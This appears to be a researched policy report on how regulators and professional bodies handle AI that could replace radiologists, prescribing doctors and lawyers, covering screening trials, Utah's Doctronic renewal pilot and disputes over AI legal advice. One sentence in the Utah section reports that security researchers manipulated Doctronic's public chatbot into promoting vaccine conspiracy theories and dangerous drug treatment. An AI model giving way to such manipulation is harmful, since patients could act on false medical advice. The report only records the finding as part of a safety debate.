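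In the model, fees stay fixed while the technology improves, although a payer could cut the fee for a report that takes half as long. The model also has one organised group that keeps the savings from AI even after the AI replaces its reports. This might describe a practice that owns its AI service, but a hospital could keep the savings while its radiologists lose their fees. If radiologists keep nothing from cases that the AI handles alone, they turn against it once it can replace about 18 percent of their reports, rather than 38 percent.

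The widening gap also depends on doctors losing equally from AI adoption in every type of case. In an extension of the model, more complex cases need more capable AI. If adoption spreads to complex cases quickly enough, AI can be less able to replace the doctor in the next case even though it has improved overall, and the gap can narrow.

Doctors may also resist autonomous AI because of its uneven performance and liability law, regardless of how it affects their income. In the model, patients would choose some reviews to guard against uneven performance, and influence adds further reviews. Radiologists can also find it hard to combine their own judgement with an AI's prediction.

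These explanations and the model all fit the societies' 2020 comments. One way to tell them apart is to compare payment systems. Fooken and colleagues predict that, for AI of the same quality, doctors paid per review will resist autonomous AI more than salaried doctors will, a difference that concern for safety alone would not produce.

Research on other supervision rules suggests that some are stricter than patients need. Studies that Fooken and colleagues cite found that looser restrictions on nurse practitioners lowered prices and increased routine care. Another study found no evidence of more deaths or complications in hospitals after states stopped requiring doctors to supervise nurse anesthetists. However, these results concern trained people, so they offer little evidence about software whose errors may repeat across thousands of scans.

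### What happened in mammography

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to inspect. Its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, according to Fooken and colleagues, although large studies found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate. Vara, a German company that sells a newer kind of screening software, says the early systems flagged too many harmless findings.

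This fits the prediction that doctors will adopt AI too widely while it adds to their income. But the payment could have encouraged clinics to use the software even if no doctor had lobbied for it. The example also shows that a technology can spread without being useful, so low adoption is not always a loss to patients.

Newer software has performed much better. The MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms in Sweden's public screening programme. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual method. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that in the other group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. One radiologist read the rest.

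The AI-supported method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. There was no significant rise in false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results, which concern interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, so a rise could mean the new method was missing tumours.

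HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The 12 percent difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was at least about as safe as double reading.

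MASAI is strong evidence that one screening programme had been using more human readings than it needed. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test autonomous AI. The 44 percent cut in readings left an average of about 1.1 per mammogram instead of two. In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads a mammogram, a similar cut would require eliminating the only human reading.

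*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, supports using AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. It combined studies of how well AI distinguishes mammograms with cancer from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was about 0.89, but the expected range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. That wide range supports the societies' argument that good results at one hospital may not carry over to another.

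Results can also change when a company updates its software. In a Norwegian study, a newer version of the program that MASAI used gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with an older version. The update made almost no difference for interval cancers.

In September 2026 Vara obtained the first European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. About 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could eventually remove much of radiologists' screening work. Vara monitors each clinic and returns all of that clinic's mammograms to radiologists if cancer detection or other measures move outside set limits.

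The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the certification tested AI as support for radiologists, who chose when to use it, rather than AI working alone. Among the 463,094 German women in the study, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, but the women had not been assigned at random.

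The certificate also does not require any screening programme to use the software. National guidelines determine whether a programme may let AI clear mammograms alone, and some do not yet permit it. Those who write the guidelines therefore hold the next veto, and they can reasonably ask for a trial of the autonomous method before they allow it.

### Salaries, fees and demand for radiologists

Danish hospital doctors, in contrast to American radiologists paid per reading, receive a salary based on their hours, so they would not lose a fee each time software replaced a reading. Researchers in Denmark used past chest X-rays from public hospitals to estimate how much work AI could save by reporting the normal ones without a radiologist. They did not measure doctors' attitudes, so the study does not test the prediction that salaried doctors would resist less. Salaried doctors might still worry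 that the hospital would eventually need fewer of them.

In the United States, payment does not clearly favour assistive AI either. ACR (2026) told the federal health department in February that Medicare usually treats AI as a practice expense or includes it in the payment for an existing service. Few imaging algorithms have their own permanent billing code. The ACR objected that radiologists receive nothing extra for checking the software's output, but it did not want a separate code for every product because that would complicate billing. It proposed linking payment to measurable improvements in care.

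Radiologists would gain from such payments, but the payments may also compensate them for real extra work. The ACR says AI currently often increases radiologists' work, because they have to review and validate its results. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of RSNA, similarly says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that programs that detect disease or prioritise urgent scans can slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true findings from the false ones.

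If so, the saving *b* is small or negative for many current products. Radiologists would have little reason to buy them, whatever their views on autonomous AI. This would also explain why adoption is slow, even if no one lobbied against it.

Software that drafts reports could save more time. In June 2026 the company Aidoc announced that the FDA had given its First Read program a Breakthrough Device Designation, which can speed up a review but does not permit sales. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read as analysing chest X-rays and drafting preliminary report text. A radiologist who corrects and signs a good draft can earn the same fee in less time, but could lose that fee if later versions became accurate enough to need no signature.

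For now, radiologists seem to have plenty of work. Siddiqui (2026), in *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*, describes a growing number of scans and a continuing shortage of radiologists. In *The Reading Room Podcast*, Hall (2026) and three breast-imaging doctors discuss whether AI could ease the shortage. Vara also cites a shortage as a reason for autonomous screening, but it sells such software and so has an interest in saying this.

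A shortage of radiologists should weaken the financial motive for resistance. The margin *θ* is the fee minus the value of the doctor's time in other work. A radiologist with a backlog can use the time AI frees to read another scan for a similar fee, so losing one report to AI costs little. In the paper's example, doctors would never oppose AI if *θ* fell from $50 to below $25 and the other values stayed the same. The societies resisted autonomous AI anyway, which suggests they worried about safety or expected the shortage to end.

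The ACR is meanwhile gaining a larger role in how clinics use AI. In 2026 its council approved standards for imaging AI, according to the ACR, and on 1 December the ACR launched an accreditation programme based on them. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that ten pilot sites will begin in early 2027. The ACR will assess how the sites choose AI products, test them locally, train staff and monitor performance. The programme will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate.

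Local testing can show whether a product works on a clinic's own patients and scanners, which addresses the problem the societies raised in 2020. It could be expensive for small practices, which the ACR says often lack the resources to check AI themselves. The ACR has asked the health department to encourage accreditation and compared it with existing federal programmes for mammography and advanced imaging. If Medicare made accreditation a condition of payment, the ACR could gain a practical veto over which clinics use imaging AI and how much human review they must keep.

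## AI prescriptions in Utah and the medical licensing board

Utah's Medical Licensing Board had no veto over an AI system that renews prescriptions, although state medical boards look like natural veto players over AI that practises medicine, since nobody may treat patients without a licence. The state let the system, from the company Doctronic, renew prescriptions, and the board learned of it after the service had opened. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the service, but the state refused the next day.

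### A waiver instead of a licence

In a regulatory sandbox, a government waives some of its rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to negotiate such waivers in any industry. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that some applicants have products whose legal status is unclear, and that others have products that break an existing rule but argue that legislators probably never meant to block them.

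The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant a waiver without working with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which the Medical Licensing Board only advises. A waiver for Doctronic therefore needed the AI office's, the division's and the company's consent, but not the board's.

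The three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. The service opened in December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. Under the agreement, the division will not punish Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also will not discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI authorised. The second promise matters most in the later stages of the pilot, when a renewal could carry the name of a doctor who had never looked at the case.

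The waiver leaves federal law and patients' right to sue unchanged. It lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more months, though either the AI office or Doctronic can end it at any time. When it ends, the ordinary ban applies again, so Doctronic will eventually need a new law or another form of permission to stay in Utah.

### What the AI may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances. Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

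Patients first prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI, and both they and patients can ask for a doctor's review.

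Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Patients pay this themselves, so Doctronic did not need a billing code or insurers' prices, both of which the automated eye exam had to wait for.

Doctors' involvement decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
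| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Accounts of these phases differ. Dinsmore, a law firm, writes that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, which would be a much shorter test. With 192 drugs covered, some would have few or no test cases. Even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 80.

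To leave phase one, Doctronic has to report how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without technical problems. The agreement sets no required minimum for any of these, so officials decide largely by their own judgement. The FDA was stricter with Sedasys, setting exact limits on failures in advance.

Doctronic must also report to the state every month on approvals, refusals and complaints, and disclose any patient harm it learns of.

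Responsibility for harm was less clear. The agreement does not require malpractice insurance, but it makes Doctronic cover any claims against the state that arise from the pilot. Doctronic's terms of service asserted that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which patients can sue a doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, later listed clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

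### The board's letter and the state's reply

Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed the letter of 20 April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board members supported exploring AI in medicine, but objected that the state had not consulted them. They wanted medical professionals to review such proposals before launch, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

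The AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They pointed out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so a suspension would not make patients safer. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The officials denied any financial interest in the result. They described the board as advisory and complained in a footnote that its members should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

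The reply addressed the immediate safety concern better than the long-term one. A doctor's approval of every renewal protects patients in phase one, but the pilot is meant to show that most renewals do not need it. Both sides accepted that clinicians should review the plan, but they disagreed over whether the state could choose those clinicians itself and whether their objections could stop the pilot.

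The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that an office with expertise in technology should defer to the licensing board on the practice of medicine. The state had the stronger legal position because the legislature had given the waiver power to the AI office and the relevant agency. Having that power did not give the state medical expertise, however, and it offered the board a role in reviewing the pilot's data and future proposals.

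Doctors' income explains little of this dispute directly, because they often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as a burden that contributes to burnout, and in Fooken and colleagues' model, doctors would welcome AI that took them over. But the proposal also predicts that the AI could handle "a significant share of routine care", including chronic conditions, which would threaten visits that doctors do bill for. Public Citizen, which has no such visits to lose, reached the same conclusion, so the safety argument does not depend on the signers' interests.

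### Renewing a drug without the full record

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, any of which can make a familiar drug unsafe. The AI office acknowledged this in its May memorandum and conceded that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

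The office replied that many ordinary renewals are no better informed. Doctors who cover for colleagues approve queues of requests with limited review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they lack. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill, such as a 30-day supply, without the prescriber's permission. The memorandum describes these comparisons as imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also found little national data on how closely doctors review renewals, so the claim that the AI is comparable is plausible but unproven.

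The case for access is easier to document. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine. Supporters of the pilot also cite an estimate that Americans' failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year. This figure overstates what the pilot could achieve. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, attributes only about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and his examples include patients who cannot afford the drug.

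The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or hold a free video appointment first. It decided against this rule because it would exclude some of the people with the worst access to care. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic recommend both options and record why patients declined them.

The memorandum was firmer about particular drugs, several of which members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned. It recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The AI could no longer renew short courses of steroids, such as prednisone, by itself.

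These proposals are hard to reconcile with the office's claim, in the same memorandum, that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory tests. They suggest that the board members had found weaknesses. The state later confirmed in its slides that it had removed one drug, clarified the process for others and strengthened the requirements on medical records. Boyd's office and the board also formed a joint working group. The board could not stop the pilot, but its members helped change its terms within weeks of their letter.

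### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Of every 100 requests, the AI approved 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the approvals agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. A second doctor reviewed those and usually thought the renewal was appropriate, which left about two of the 72 that neither doctor supported. Doctors thought about nine of the 28 referrals were overly cautious.

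These figures are encouraging, but they come from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample. The 97 percent approval rate reported by Fierce Healthcare includes every renewal that at least one of the two doctors considered appropriate. Both doctors also relied on the AI's questions, so they could miss a problem it never asked about. The state says doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

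An earlier figure, Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026), has less bearing on renewals. According to the company's proposal, the figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, and Doctronic's founders took part in the study. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of those visits, and the patients were not seeking renewals of long-term drugs.

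After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* reports that security researchers tricked a Doctronic chatbot into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories and recommending dangerous drug treatment, and that flaws remained after they alerted the company. They tested the public chatbot, not the renewal service, a difference that The Next Web (2026) considers reassuring but not conclusive. The AI office says that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that the system cannot dispense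 controlled substances.

The country's main doctors' organisations remain opposed to unreviewed renewals. Axios reports that the American Medical Association has warned against AI prescriptions. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June, urging it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe, effective and fair. The college said a study should look for problems the AI missed, as well as measure how often it agreed with doctors. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, could weaken the review in phase one as well.

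Renewals without a doctor's review had not begun by August 2026, when Pavelle said that doctors were still "in the loop" while the AI did all the work. The plan removed doctors only in later phases, although Fortune (2026) had reported in January that the system needed no doctor. After eight months, the pilot was still assistive AI, and Doctronic was paying a physician to review every $4 renewal. The pilot needed an extension to continue past 24 October, when its original 12-month term ended.

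### The FDA's unused veto

Utah can waive only its own laws. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Legal scholars have argued that a system like Doctronic's is probably a medical device, because it makes a treatment decision instead of supporting a clinician who makes one. Public Citizen cites two articles that take this view, including Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). If this view is right, the FDA could require Doctronic to show that its system is safe and effective before selling the service, as the maker of the automated eye exam had to.

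The FDA therefore appears to hold a veto that it has chosen not to use. This helps Doctronic for now but gives it little security, since the agency could use the veto after an injury or a change of leadership. The state has also sent mixed messages about the pilot's aim. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the senator who sponsored the sandbox law says the pilot follows the principle of "doctor, not device", with automation supporting human judgement, but in phase three doctors would review at most 10 percent of renewals.

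### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme while the dispute continued. In March 2026 it granted Legion Health a waiver for renewals of psychiatric drugs, including common antidepressants. The state cited shortages of mental health providers in most of its counties.

In October, Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI system issue first prescriptions, for acne. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, which Doctronic's system does not have to make. Nolla Health starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Doctors must still review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). Acne is a cautious place to start because a delay or mistake is usually less dangerous than with a heart drug, although some acne medicines have serious side effects.

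The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months from the day Nolla opens to customers, whereas Doctronic's 12 months began when the parties signed. It also preserves legal remedies for people who are "physically harmed", which is narrower than "harmed" in Doctronic's agreement.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. Nolla needed a separate agreement, so its arrival was not quite scope creep in this sense, but each approval makes the next one easier to defend.

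According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, the company August AI and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the programme by 9 October. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals and to give its opinion on permanent rules, including a licence for AI that would follow an FDA evaluation and a supervised "digital residency". The state lists Mello as an adviser. The board and other critics now have more chance to influence AI prescribing than before the launch, but the state still makes the final decisions.

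### States that restrict AI

Illinois, by contrast, bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and some other support. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

Utah faced a similar question in 2024, when it made its first sandbox agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health app for young people. TechBuzz News (2024) reports that the company has 30 days to correct the app if it strays into conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold. The same conversation could therefore lead to a correction in Utah and a fine in Illinois. The Illinois law protects patients from untested therapy and therapists from a competitor before there is evidence of how well a particular system works. Utah's approach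 produces that evidence, but some patients use the product before the evidence is available.

Arizona and Texas have created AI sandboxes and Wyoming is preparing one. Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona. In Congress, Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, in January 2025. It would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would remove much of the legal doubt about Utah's pilot, but it would also formally require the FDA's consent, and Doctronic currently has only Utah's.

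## Legal advice from AI and the lawyers' monopoly

Lawyers have stronger legal control over their work than Utah's Medical Licensing Board had over AI prescriptions. American states reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers, and a bar association can threaten an unlicensed competitor with legal action within weeks of its launch. Such threats have worked best against small companies that openly sell legal help, but they have done little about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people now ask the same questions.

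### Who writes the rules and whom they bind

Legislatures and state supreme courts write the rules against the unauthorised practice of law, which broadly means advising or representing someone else on a legal matter without a licence. State bars, attorneys general and prosecutors enforce them. The rules exempt people who handle their own cases, a right that dates from 1789 in federal courts (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). A person who drafts her own complaint with a chatbot's help therefore breaks no rule, but it is much less clear whether the company behind the chatbot does.

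Legal practice in America was once more open. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Other states worried about incompetent representatives. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, citing the client's need for protection against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began to do transactional and clerical legal work, and lawyers faced well-funded competitors. Illinois banned corporations from selling legal services in 1917. Concern for both clients and lawyers' income has shaped the rules on who may practise law ever since.

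When a company advertises legal help, a bar association knows where to send a warning letter and can use the advertisement as evidence of the offence. It doesn't learn who gets legal help from a general chatbot or what the chatbot told them, because the conversations are private and the users have no reason to complain. The chatbot's maker is easy to find, but its product has many uses besides legal help, and it can afford years of litigation.

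### DoNotPay and the parking tickets

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". In early 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have its AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He dropped the plan after several state bars threatened the company. One of them mentioned a referral to the district attorney and a possible prison sentence, according to PC Gamer's *State bar associations shout objection your honor to scare AI lawyer away*. Browder said the threat was enough to make him stop, even if no charges followed. The bars' letters stopped the experiment before any court considered whether it was illegal or whether the AI gave good advice.

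The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, later alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its legal features. The company had also advertised that it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, as the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports. It also had to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features.

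The FTC's order forbids DoNotPay from claiming that it can replace a professional unless it has evidence. A company with a good product can meet that condition, but the quality of its product does not exempt it from a rule against unauthorised practice, which depends on who gives the advice.

In Israel, the Bar Association acted even earlier in a product's life, when LoFrayer had been running for about three weeks. The service asked drivers to scan a parking or traffic ticket and answer some questions, then wrote an appeal. Drivers could send the appeal themselves for free or pay 35 shekels (about $10) to have LoFrayer submit it. In June 2026 the bar's Committee for the Defense of the Profession gave the founder, David Popovich, three days to take the site down or face an application for an injunction, according to Globes' *Lawyers threaten startup offering AI parking ticket appeals*. The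 bar based its threat on section 20 of the Bar Association Law of 1961, according to Spokes Wiki's *LoFrayer vs. the Israel Bar Association*. Popovich refused to take the site down.

The committee's chair, Yosef Weitzman, argued that only a lawyer may give legal advice and that letting software replace lawyers would lead to software that replaces doctors and offers drugs. He also said a lawyer who handles such cases had complained to him about losing clients. Popovich challenged him to produce one invoice from a lawyer who had appealed against a 250-shekel ticket. Few people would pay a lawyer to contest such a small fine, so most of the app's users would probably have paid the fine otherwise.

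Popovich asked why the bar did not sue Google, since people also use its Gemini chatbot for legal claims. Weitzman answered that consulting Gemini is "like consulting his neighbor", whereas LoFrayer was a commercial substitute for a lawyer. His distinction follows how the companies present themselves. A driver could give Gemini a photo of the same ticket and receive much the same letter, although nobody designed Gemini for traffic appeals.

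### Upsolve and free speech

If legal advice is speech, the US Constitution might limit how far a state can reserve it for lawyers. Upsolve, a nonprofit, has been testing this in New York since 2022. It wants to train volunteers who are not lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. According to Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief*, about a quarter of the cases in New York's courts concern consumer debt, and a defendant who does not respond properly loses by default. The state offers a one-page checkbox form for answering the suit, but many defendants need help choosing the right boxes.

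A federal judge found in 2022 that the ban probably violated Upsolve's freedom of speech, and stopped the state from enforcing it against the programme. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed this in September 2025 in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James*. It accepted that the rules restrict speech, but classed them as neutral about its content. A neutral rule has to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", which means the state must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The state need not choose the least restrictive rule available.

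Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Kaplan reasoned that people facing a lawsuit are especially likely to rely on bad advice and suffer for it. New York lets anyone publish general guidance, so Upsolve could post its whole training guide online but could not discuss a person's case with them. Kaplan also noted that volunteers could qualify for an exemption after two semesters of law school if a lawyer-run programme supervised them.

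The distinction matters for AI because a chatbot turns general guidance into advice on one person's case. A company could publish a guide to New York's debt form without a licence, but software that reads a user's court papers and recommends which boxes to tick gives advice that Upsolve's volunteers are not allowed to give. Kaplan did not rule on software, and a company could argue that its user is only using an interactive book.

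Kaplan decided the case without hearing evidence. The Institute for Justice (2026), whose lawyers represent Upsolve, objects that by his reasoning no evidence could show that a licensing law restricts too much speech. Upsolve's programme had operated under the injunction, so its results could have informed the decision. But Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* notes that groups representing poor consumers took opposite sides in the earlier appeal. People who have lost money to unlicensed advisers are often poor too.

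On 30 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision. The next day, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, it reversed a ruling for Colorado in a dispute over licensed counsellors' talk therapy (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Round-Up*, 2026). Upsolve has appealed again. Berry and Greenberg (2026) argue in a supporting brief, *Upsolve v. James*, that speech is fully protected even when it concerns a licensed field, and that lawyers promoted the licensing restrictions to limit competition. *Chiles* may help Upsolve less than its timing suggests, because Colorado had singled out one kind of therapy, while New York forbids unlicensed legal advice whatever its content.

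### Arizona and Utah

State supreme courts can relax the rules without waiting for a constitutional ruling. In 2020 Arizona's supreme court abolished its ban on technology companies, investors and other outsiders owning law firms. It also began to license paraprofessionals to handle some kinds of cases. Utah's supreme court opened a legal sandbox the same year, separate from the state's later programme for AI prescriptions. Within the sandbox, the court could waive the ownership rule and let software, or people without a law licence, give legal advice.

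Letting non-lawyers give legal advice probably matters more to people on low incomes than letting outsiders own law firms. A firm with outside investors may still have to pay a lawyer for each piece of advice, whereas Upsolve wants New York to let trained volunteers give advice for free.

The risk to clients is hard to judge from complaints alone, because a client who loses a case through bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad.

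### People who ask a chatbot

Estimates of how many people take legal questions to AI vary widely. Hollenbeck's *Survey* (2026) reports that 65 percent of Americans surveyed for Rev, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, said they had asked a chatbot for legal help. That is hard to believe, because a month later Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that only about half of adults used chatbots for anything. In Britain, the charity Justice and the Administrative Fairness Lab found that a quarter of young people used AI for legal needs, including explaining jargon, drafting complaints and checking what their lawyers had told them, according to Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026).

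Court records give firmer evidence. Shah and Levy examined 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. The share involving people without a lawyer had been about 11 percent for two decades, but it reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase came in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to tell a clear story in the right format. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a nearly identical rise among plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 percent.

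Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. It gave one false positive in 800 checks on complaints written before ChatGPT.

AI drafting explains only part of the rise. If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed level, the change from 11 to 16.8 percent would mean that nearly four in ten self-represented cases in 2025 were additional to the earlier level. The detector flagged 10.5 percent of that year's complaints. It would miss people who used AI for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves, as some probably did. Other causes may also have contributed. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they attribute too much of it to AI, and that they treat people as a burden for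 using the only help they can afford.

More filings have not brought many more victories. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), judges dismissed about 60 percent of self-represented cases before AI and 63 percent since. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, while outright wins stayed below 1 percent. If AI has drawn in people with weaker cases, these steady rates could hide some benefit to those who would have sued anyway. Some litigants also value simply being heard. Zhong, a Google engineering manager who speaks English as a second language, used AI to bring suits over the treatment of Asian American applicants. He told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*), and he has had some early success.

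Judges and opponents bear part of the burden. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than they did before AI. Each entry, such as a motion or an order, takes someone's time, and only Congress can add federal judgeships.

### Invented cases and somebody to blame

AI systems sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. A lawyer can check a citation in minutes, but a layperson may not know to check it. Lawyers have filed invented precedents too, so a licence does not prevent the mistake, though it does give the court somebody to punish. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Суд обязал адвоката выплатить 5000 шекелей за придуманные ИИ прецеденты* (2026) reported that an Israeli court had made a lawyer pay 5,000 shekels over precedents invented by AI. The court held that an apology might reduce the amount but could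 not excuse the lawyer from paying personally.

Confidentiality is another advantage of using a lawyer. *Loose AI Prompts Sink Ships* (Schlissel and Caffarone, 2026) discusses a February ruling by the New York federal judge Jed Rakoff on a defendant's questions to an AI system. Rakoff held that the conversations were not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). If a person describes the weak points of their case to a chatbot, the other side may therefore be able to use the conversation as evidence.

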